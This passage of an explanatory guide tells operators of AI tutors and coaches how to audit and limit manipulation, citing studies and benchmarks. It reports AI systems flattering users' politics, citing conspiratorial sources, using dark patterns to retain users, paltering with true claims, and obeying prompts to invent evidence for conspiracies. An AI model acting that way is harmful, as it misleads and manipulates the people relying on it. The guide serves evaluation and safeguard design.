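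Surveying some of the users can correct this bias. Suppose the average predicted shift across 10,000 lessons is 2.0 points, and the operator surveys a random 500 of the students before and after their lessons. If their actual shifts exceed the predictions by 1.3 points on average, the corrected estimate is 3.3 points. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) uses it to study whether models answer factual questions about political candidates differently depending on what they assume about the user's beliefs.

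With a correlation of 0.46, adding the predictions to the 500 surveys would reduce the margin of error only modestly, from 2.0 points to about 1.8. Surveying a quarter more students would reduce it by about as much. The surveys would still need a comparison group.

Screening individual conversations is harder still, because undue influence may be rare. In a hypothetical example, a program checks 10,000 coaching conversations, correctly flags 70 percent of those with undue influence, and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest.

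| Conversations with undue influence | Correctly flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10 percent) | 700 | 450 | 61 percent |
| 100 (1 percent) | 70 | 495 | 12 percent |
| 10 (0.1 percent) | 7 | 500 | 1 percent |

The program is equally accurate in every row. In the middle row, a reviewer would read about eight flagged conversations for each real case, and the program would miss 30 others. Flags like these can help people decide which conversations to read, but an operator should not use them to warn a user automatically or to report that 5.65 percent of its conversations are manipulative.

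The example also overstates how well flagging works. If predictions and actual shifts followed bell curves with a correlation of 0.46, flagging the 565 highest predictions would catch only about a third of the 100 largest shifts. Many of those shifts might be welcome because they are in target beliefs.

An operator comparing screening programs needs both the false positive rate and the false negative rate, because a single accuracy figure can hide a problem with either. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) measures both when it tests whether models can tell which replies changed the mind of the person who wrote the original post. In that test, a false positive means the model overestimated a weak argument, and a false negative means it missed an argument that worked.

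### Auditing an assistant with matched questions

To detect a slant, an operator can ask its assistant the same question many times while varying one thing, such as what the assistant knows about the user. This doesn't require real users or private messages.

In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) used this method to test how memory affects the sources an assistant cites. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. The search tool always returned the same ten articles for a given question. In each run, the assistant had either no memory of the user or a single short one, such as "The user identifies as a Republican." Hagar repeated every combination ten times, producing 3,000 answers.

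One memory, that the user kept a houseplant on their desk, served as a placebo. It had no detectable effect on the citations, so just having a memory does not explain the other results. A memory that the user liked a particular publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources. The Republican memory moved citations to the right, by about as much as swapping one left-leaning source for a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. The Democrat memory moved them to the left by a smaller amount, which could be due to chance. The effect may have been smaller because the models' first citations already leaned left.

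The most worrying memory described the user as distrusting mainstream media and developing a theory about the integrity of the election. Adding it raised the share of answers citing an article with a false or conspiratorial claim by 6.3 percentage points on average. Claude Opus 5.5 accounted for much of this increase, with its share rising from 24 to 54 percent, whereas the three OpenAI models never cited such an article. An answer can cite an article to criticise it, and Hagar did not measure what readers would have believed. Still, while a user who likes a newspaper may welcome seeing it cited, it is hard to imagine a student asking a tutor for less reliable sources.

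Answers can also differ in whether the assistant takes a position. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 conversations with six systems. Scripted users revealed a randomly assigned view through small talk, asked a question, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, GPT-5.5 took a position with nearly everyone and leaned towards each user's own view, while Google's Gemma 4 refused everyone. Claude Opus 4.8 answered strongly conservative users 35 percent of the time and almost never answered anyone else. An audit that discarded refusals as missing data would have missed this unequal treatment.

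Timoneda also compared two releases of Grok. The newer one stopped accommodating liberal users on abortion but continued to accommodate conservatives. Its average position stayed about the same, so an operator that tracked only the average would have missed the change.

Updates can also arrive unannounced. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models more than 12,000 questions almost every day from July to November 2024. Answers shifted abruptly on several dates. A known update to GPT-4o explained the shift on 2 October, but several Claude and GPT models changed at once on 3 September, and the researchers could not identify the cause. The changes were mostly small differences in wording, but they lasted. Answers also varied from day to day even when the researchers had set the models to minimise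 randomness, so a single changed answer is weak evidence that a model has been updated.

Cen and colleagues detected these shifts by turning each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measuring how far it was from that model's usual answer. A tutor's operator can use this method to detect that its lessons about strikes have changed since Tuesday, but someone still has to read the lessons to find out whether they became less fair.

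For the history tutor, an auditor might ask "Why did the Seattle strike end?" in four versions, one with a note that the student's mother is a union organiser, one with a note that she owns a shop, one with an irrelevant note and one with no note. Another comparison could separate the effect of who the student is from the effect of what the student has said. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) does this by giving a model a political label, a stated opinion, both or neither. The operator can then record which side each lesson presents first, how many words it gives to each side, which sources it cites and whether the tutor declines to answer.

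If 50 percent of lessons in one group and 60 percent in the other open with the grievances, a test needs about 385 lessons in each group to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The lessons should cover many differently worded questions, because 385 answers to one question would reveal little about the rest of the course.

The audit should run on the actual product wherever possible. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) notes, for example, that auditors who test a copy of the tutor Khanmigo cannot judge the real tutor's mathematics, because the real tutor has a calculator and the copy does not. The paper also recommends defining a good answer in advance, since a refusal that would be poor service from a shop's chatbot may be the right response from a tutor.

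### Benchmarks of manipulative design

Operators can also run a ready-made test, *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). It has 660 prompts meant to draw out six "dark patterns", a term from web design for features that steer people against their own intentions. The patterns include favouring the developer's products, building a false friendship to keep the user, and "sneaking", which means changing the meaning of a text when asked only to rephrase or summarise it. Three language models judged the replies. Across 14 models, all now old, 48 percent of replies showed the pattern the prompt tested for.

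*DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues) extended the test to 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English and nearly 40 models. The average rate in English was 28.9 percent. That does not show an improvement since the original test, because the prompts, categories and judges also changed. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest English rate, at 11.7 percent, and Gemma 3 27B had the highest, at 43.6 percent. Newer models have replaced both.

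The averages combine patterns with very different rates. Attempts to keep the user appeared in 75 percent of English replies to prompts of that type, but false claims to human qualities appeared in only 2 percent. One of the new categories, with a rate of about 18 percent, covers replies that exploit a user's admitted ignorance to recommend something that benefits the developer or a third party. This category is especially relevant to tutoring because students admit ignorance in almost every lesson.

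The researchers wrote the prompts to provoke manipulation, so these figures do not estimate how often it happens in ordinary use. Most operators also add a system prompt, which may increase or reduce manipulation. An operator should run the benchmark on its assistant with that prompt in place and compare versions, rather than rely on the underlying model's published score. It should also use judge models from more than one developer, because Kran and colleagues found signs that Gemini scored brand bias in Google's models more leniently than the other judges did.

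A low DarkBench score has limited meaning for a coach because the benchmark uses single prompts and cannot detect a friendship the coach builds over three months. It may also count a warm reply to a lonely user as an attempt to keep them as a user, even when the coach goes on to suggest calling a friend.

### A procedure with human review

An operator can combine these methods, using each only for the job it suits. Nobody has tested the full combination, so the operator should treat the first few months of using it as a trial.

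1. **Before each release**, run the matched questions and a benchmark such as DarkBench on the old and new versions. Run the matched questions again every week, in case the model's developer changes something unannounced.
2. **After release**, have software search a random sample of conversations for specific acts, such as describing a paid option at length and a free one in a line, discouraging the user from asking friends for help, or giving the student's political opinion as settled fact. The same rules on notice and refusal apply as for topic counts, and the software should remove names first.
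3. **Each month**, predict shifts in the side beliefs listed before the trial, and average them by topic and version. Correct the averages with surveys, and never store a predicted belief in a user's profile.
4. **Give reviewers a mixture** of flagged and unflagged conversations without telling them which is which. Two people should read each one separately and answer specific questions before they discuss it. They need to see the user's stated goal and, for a coach, the earlier conversations that explain a remark.

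Reviewers need to read some of the unflagged conversations to find out what the software misses. In the example with 100 real cases, 30 are among the 9,435 unflagged conversations. A random sample of 300 unflagged conversations would contain about one real case on average, and almost 40 percent of such samples would contain none. Finding none shows only that the true rate among unflagged conversations is probably below 1 percent, which could still mean more than 90 missed cases.

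Reviewers should also watch for problems that aren't on the list and add them to the next search. If they find that a coach often responds to a lapse by mentioning the user's children, the operator can look for the cause in the system prompt. If the matched questions show a slant but reviewers see nothing wrong in any single lesson, the operator should trust the comparison and test the lessons on students.

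## Choosing safeguards and testing whether they work

An operator that finds a slant in its history tutor can rewrite the system prompt, warn students or switch to another model. Each safeguard stops only some kinds of influence, and some safeguards make the assistant worse at its job. A designer would usually start with the instructions to the model, because they are the easiest to change, then decide what to tell users, and then consider the model developer's rules and the operator's own business targets.

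### Telling the assistant to be accurate

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an accuracy rule helps when someone has told a model to mislead. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and discussed it with a language model. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

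| Model in the first three experiments | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

Without the accuracy rule, the models raised belief about as easily as they lowered it. The rule cut the harmful effect by more than half without detectably weakening the useful one, so designers give up very little by using it.

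It worked in two ways. In about 15 percent of the conversations where the model was meant to promote a theory, it did not, often because the accurate facts led it to argue against the theory. In those conversations, belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points. In the rest, the model still promoted the theory but with weaker material, and its effect was 64 percent of ordinary GPT-4o's.

The remaining effect came largely from true claims. Under the accuracy rule, belief still rose by 5.1 points in the quarter of promoting conversations with the most accurate claims. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression. A history tutor could do this and still pass a fact-check by describing the kitchens that Seattle's strikers ran to feed the city and leaving out the streetcars that stopped running.

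An accuracy rule probably protects users' opinions less than their beliefs about conspiracies. A false theory has little good evidence behind it, so it is hard to defend truthfully. But plenty of accurate material supports each side of whether strikes are justified, so a tutor could present only one side all term without breaking the rule.

Testing for accuracy therefore takes two checks. The first compares each claim in a lesson with the course material. For the second, historians with different views agree on a list of, say, 12 facts that any fair account of the strike would include, and software counts how often each one appears across several hundred lessons. If the strikers' kitchens appear in nearly every lesson and the stopped streetcars in half of them, the tutor has failed the test, even if it never made a false statement.

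When a mistake gets through, a correction can help. After the conversations, the researchers told misled participants what had happened and had a model rebut each false claim. Among people who had talked with ordinary GPT-4o, belief fell by 15.4 points, to slightly below where it had started. But they were corrected immediately, whereas an operator may discover an error weeks later. If the problem was the tutor's selection of what to include, there is no false claim to rebut, and the operator has to send students what the lesson left out.

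### Presenting competing views and keeping to the lesson

A designer can tell the assistant to describe the main positions on contested questions, withhold its own opinion and stay on the subject the user asked about.

Evidence for the first instruction is encouraging but indirect. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, users' beliefs changed little on average after they talked with the two chatbots told to present both sides. But every chatbot without a hidden aim had this instruction, so the experiment cannot show how much the instruction contributed.

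Having a tutor withhold its opinions is easy to check but does less to limit its influence on users' beliefs. The AI summaries of the Seattle strike shifted readers' views even though nobody had told the model to take a side. A tutor that says "I don't take positions on this" after a slanted lesson might make the lesson seem more neutral than it was.

Keeping a tutor to the lesson reduces how often users encounter political remarks. This works well for algebra but does little for history, where the syllabus is full of politics. The rule also does harm if the tutor applies it to the student's questions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public rules for how its models should behave, argues that refusing to discuss a polarising topic is itself a kind of agenda, because it favours the accepted view. The rule should therefore limit what the tutor brings up and leave the student free to ask about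 anything related to the subject.

Developers test even-handedness with matched requests. Anthropic's method, published in November 2025, gives a model the same task from two political sides, such as defending each party's health policy. A second model grades whether the two replies are equally thorough and acknowledge opposing arguments, and whether the first model refused either request. A month earlier, OpenAI had published a different test, which varied the political slant of the question and looked for replies that covered one side more fully or echoed the user's slant. Both companies graded their own models and have since replaced the ones they tested.

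A good score on such a test is only weak evidence of how a tutor will teach. A model can write equally strong essays for two parties when asked, and still open every lesson on the strike with the workers' grievances. The Seattle strike also has no mirror image to compare it with, so the operator can write its own pairs of claims for simulated students to make. One student might suggest that the strikers were all revolutionaries, and another that the employers were all profiteers. The tutor fails if it corrects one exaggeration more often than the other. The operator should count refusals too, since Timoneda found that some models answer one side and refuse the other.

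The main objection to balance is that it misleads people when the evidence is one-sided. A coach that gave equal time to the view that heavy drinking is harmless would misinform its user. OpenAI tries to avoid this by asking its models to give each view attention in proportion to how widely people accept it and how well evidence supports it, and by rejecting false neutrality where no reasonable opposing view exists. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's equivalent document, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to present several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, and to remain factually accurate on political subjects.

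OpenAI's two measures can conflict, because a popular belief may have little evidence behind it. A designer can settle most cases in advance by sorting the questions in a course into three groups. The tutor states the dates of the strike as facts. It presents the reasons the strike collapsed as a dispute among historians and gives more space to the better-supported explanations. Whether workers today should strike depends partly on values, so the tutor gives the strongest arguments on each side without ranking them. The sorting can itself be biased, for example if a designer treats a favourite theory as settled, so people with different politics should check it.

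### Warning users

A notice tells users that the assistant may be trying to persuade them, so that they examine its arguments more carefully. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a short notice in two studies with 3,208 Americans. Participants discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 in one study and one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5 in the other. The researchers had told both models to change people's minds. Before the conversation, some participants read that language models can make honest mistakes, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue.

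The researchers estimate that warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 37 to 60. That figure depends on their method, which was to calculate a percentage for each topic or persuasion strategy and then combine the percentages. On a 100-point scale, people without a warning moved by an average of 8.4 points, and warnings reduced that shift by about 2.1 points, or about a quarter. Warnings helped by either calculation, but 48 percent may overstate the effect a user would notice on a typical topic.

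General trust in AI fell by only 0.8 points out of 100, which could be due to chance. In the second study, also telling some people which side the model would argue for made no detectable difference.

The model in these studies was trying to persuade people, so the warning was justified. But a warning can also make people resist an assistant that is right. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, by Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison, examined this with 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person discussed the misconception with GPT-4.1, which tried to persuade them of the view most academic economists hold and had instructions not to invent evidence.

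| Message before the conversation | Fall in agreement with the misconception, on a scale from 0 to 4 |
|---|---|
| None | 1.20 |
| ChatGPT's training data favours the other party | 0.93 |
| The same, plus facts and a photograph linking OpenAI's chief executive to that party | 0.86 |

The partisan messages weakened the correction by 23 and 28 percent. Among people who saw no message, 34 percent gave up the misconception completely, compared with 22 percent of those who saw the strongest message. Transcripts show that the strongest message made people write and argue more, which suggests they resisted the model instead of ignoring it. They were also less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again. Some of the six beliefs are more open to dispute than a wrong date, but the result is still a warning for tutors, whose job includes correcting mistakes.

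A fourth group read a general notice that AI can be biased despite its developers' efforts, and that users should treat it as a helpful tool and not the final word. The notice had no detectable effect. Orchinik and Rand also used a general notice, but they told people that a model might have a motive to persuade them. People may be more wary when warned of a possible motive than when warned of possible error. The two experiments also used different topics and models, so other explanations are possible.

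Neither result guarantees that a notice will work elsewhere. Warnings about biased autocomplete did not reduce its influence, perhaps because writers come to see the suggested words as their own. Labels on sponsored books also made no clear difference in the shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues. In both chat experiments, people read the notice just before a single conversation, but a student who sees the same notice above every lesson may stop reading it.

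Suppose a general warning reduced all of a history tutor's effects on students by a quarter. A 4-point shift in opinions on strikes would fall to 3 points, but an 8-point gain in test scores would fall to 6. Most students would reject that tradeoff. A notice about the particular lesson could interfere less with learning: "This lesson follows accounts that focus on the strikers. Other historians give more weight to the effect on the city." This shows students where to be careful without giving them a reason to doubt the dates.

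To find out whether a notice has this effect, an operator needs four groups, one for each combination of a fair or slanted lesson with or without the notice. A good notice reduces the shift caused by the slanted lesson and leaves learning from the fair lesson unchanged. The test needs many participants, because showing that a notice matters more for one lesson than the other takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size. The operator should also tell participants beforehand that some lessons may be one-sided, and give them the missing side afterwards.

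### Teaching users how models work

Teaching users about AI goes further than showing them a notice. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) introduces LLMimic, an interactive tutorial in which people play the part of a language model being trained. They predict text, learn from examples of good answers and adapt to human ratings. In a preregistered experiment, the tutorial improved people's knowledge of AI and weakened the effects of persuasive AI.

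A school could teach such a lesson once, before pupils start using a tutor, and it might help them with other chatbots too. But it takes class time, and a pupil can know that ratings can reward flattery without knowing whether today's lesson left something out. An operator that tries it should test pupils a month later on two short lessons, one fair and one slanted. It should check that they can tell which is which, and count the training as a failure if they have only become more suspicious of both.

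### What the model developers require

An operator usually builds on a model whose developer has already tried to limit manipulation. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| May the assistant steer users by choosing what to emphasise? | Not in pursuit of an agenda of its own | Not in a way that creates a false impression |
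| What does it do with political opinions? | Presents an objective view by default, and takes no side on most moral questions | Gives balanced information and generally offers no unsolicited opinions |
| Can an operator change that default? | Yes, it can even ask for answers from one political side | Yes, but it cannot have Claude give users false information that could deceive them |
| How does it treat reliance? | It may not undermine the user's wish for human relationships, and operators cannot override this | It accepts reliance that the user would endorse on reflection |

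The third row matters most for a tutor. In one of OpenAI's examples, an operator tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI treats a one-sided reply as correct. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. It says some intentional deception breaks its usage policies, and it does not let other companies' customisations introduce such biases into ChatGPT itself where users expect objectivity. In a separate explanation, OpenAI argues that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging morality on a very broad scale. That worry is reasonable, but OpenAI's approach leaves students dependent on the operator's honesty.

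Designers could borrow a test for manipulation from Askell and Carlsmith, who treat it as a red flag if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, or that the person would be upset to discover. They also distinguish a user who wants a piece of code from one who wants to learn to program. Writing the code helps the first user but may not help the second. A tutor should assume that every student wants to learn unless the student asks for something else.

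Both documents change over time. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added principles for users aged 13 to 17 in December 2025, such as encouraging them to involve parents and other trusted adults when serious risks arise. In August 2026, it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. These changes affect school tutors, so an operator should read the notes with each update.

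Both companies admit that their models don't always follow their published rules. The fourth experiment by Costello and colleagues shows how far a model's behavior can depart from such rules. The researchers told four newer models to promote conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 complied in 97 percent of its conversations, and about 41 percent of its claims were false. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 also usually complied, and all three models raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 complied in only 21 percent of its conversations and mostly argued against the theories, so belief fell by 14 points.

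Newer models have replaced all four, and the ranking may have changed. An operator can run a similar check before choosing a model, without involving users. The operator adds a plainly bad instruction to the system prompt, such as one to hide every argument against strikes, and counts how often the model obeys. A model that refuses gives some protection if a careless or partisan employee later edits the prompt.

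ChatGPT's study mode, Claude's learning mode and Gemini's Guided Learning steer the model towards questions, hints and checks of understanding. Like other hint-giving tutors, they aim to keep the student working. But they don't remove a slant, because a tutor can lead a student to a one-sided conclusion through questions as well as statements. For example, "Why do you think the workers felt they had no choice?" presupposes that they felt this way.

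### Revenue that depends on use

An operator that charges 10 dollars a month for a coach earns 30 dollars from a user who learns to manage alone in three months, and 120 from one who stays for a year. An operator that sells advertising also gains when users stay longer, and when they talk about things they might buy. These incentives can matter even if nobody writes "make users dependent" in a system prompt. If staff compare twenty versions of a coach and always keep the one with the longest conversations, they will tend to select whatever holds people's attention, including flattery.

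In March 2026, OpenAI changed GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce teasers such as "You'll never believe…". A tutor could use such teasers to keep a student reading after the problem is solved. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, by adding something to the user's life. An operator can undo that aim by choosing prompts based on how much time users spend.

Designers can choose between versions of a tutor or coach by comparing users' unaided test scores or progress towards their goals, rather than time spent or message counts. They can also keep advertisements and the operator's paid products out of the model's instructions, so that the prompt gives the model no reason to recommend them. If the operator charges a fixed price for a three-month programme, it earns nothing extra by delaying a user's independence.

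These changes cost money, and a new target can create its own problem. A coach that earns a bonus when users reach their goals might talk them into easier ones. To check whether a retention target rewards dependence, the operator can compare the version that keeps users longest with the version that helps them most. The target does reward dependence if users of the first version are more likely to agree that "I cannot manage without this assistant" and have made no more progress.

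### The history tutor

A short system prompt for the history tutor might read:

> You help students prepare for an exam on the Seattle General Strike. Ask for an attempt before you explain, and give more help if the student stays stuck. State dates and events plainly, using the course material. Over the lesson, cover every item on the attached list, which includes the workers' demands, the services the strikers kept running, the disruption to the city and the reasons the strike ended. Where historians disagree, say so and describe the main explanations in proportion to the evidence. Correct factual mistakes whichever side they favour. Do not bring up present-day politics. If the student does, give the strongest arguments on each side and do not share your own opinion. You may show these instructions to anyone who asks.

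The last line is necessary because OpenAI's models do not reveal the text of such instructions by default. The prompt does not specify the order of topics. Software can randomly choose whether the demands or the disruption come first, and insert that choice into each lesson. This prevents the tutor from pushing all its students in the same direction, but the order may still influence each student.

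The operator should decide what counts as failure before it looks at any lessons. It might generate 400 lessons from 100 differently worded questions and reject the prompt if items that favour one side appear at least 10 percentage points less often than items that favour the other. It should also run the paired questions about revolutionaries and profiteers. These checks take about a day, and the operator can repeat them whenever the model changes.

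A prompt that passes still needs a trial, because the lessons might cover every item but describe one side more warmly. The operator can reuse the design, giving the comparison group a chapter that historians with opposing views have approved. If approval of strikes among people who took the lessons differs from the chapter group's by more than the limit the operator set in advance, the prompt has failed, even if the lessons look balanced.

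The same trial can test several safeguards at once. To learn whether the list of required items, the random order and the lesson notice each help, the operator can randomly assign each student to one of the eight possible combinations. Each safeguard is then used with half the students, so one trial measures all three about as precisely as it would measure any one alone. The method works best if the safeguards act independently. If the notice only helps when the list is missing, the operator would need many more students to detect that.

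### The drinking coach

The woman who wants to drink less needs different protection, because her coach is more likely to change how she sees herself than how she votes. Its prompt might read:

> You help an adult drink less. Their goal appears below in their own words, with its date. Before suggesting any reduction, ask whether they have had shaking, sweating or seizures after stopping drinking. If so, tell them to get medical advice before cutting down. If they have these symptoms now, tell them to get urgent medical care. Ask why they want to change, and do not suggest reasons about their character or family. Give risks as numbers where good figures exist. After a lapse, ask what happened and what they want to do next. Do not use guilt, exaggerated fear or disappointment. If they choose a new goal, mention any serious risk once, then help with the new goal unless it is dangerous in itself.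 Encourage support from people they trust. Do not recommend paid products. Send fewer messages over time, following the agreed schedule.

Balance matters less for the coach than for the tutor. The user has asked for help drinking less, so the coach needn't argue for drinking more. It does have to be accurate about the risks and accept her decision about the Friday pints.

The most serious failure is missing a sign of dangerous withdrawal. The operator can write several hundred messages that mention seizures or shaking in different ways, including slang and passing remarks, and run each one many times. If the coach gives the right medical advice in all of 3,000 varied tests, the true failure rate on messages like these is probably below 0.1 percent. Real users will describe symptoms in ways the testers didn't think of, so the operator should back up the prompt with fixed software that detects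 these symptoms and shows medical advice.

Other failures take longer to appear. A simulated user can report a lapse every week for three months, mention her children in passing, and then ask to keep her Friday drinks. Reviewers read the later conversations and look for the first message in which the coach uses her children to make her feel guilty, or brings up the Friday drinks again after she has decided. Testing only the first ten messages would miss a coach that follows its instructions at first but drifts from them once it has months of notes.

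Simulated users have no beliefs to measure, so the operator also needs a trial with real people. The trial can compare the coach with an app that offers the same drink diary and plans but no conversation. The main outcomes are how much people drink and how strongly they agree with "I am a weak person" and "I cannot cope without this coach", during the programme and a month after it ends. If both groups cut down about equally but the coach's users feel less able to cope alone, the operator should offer the diary without the coach until it fixes the problem.
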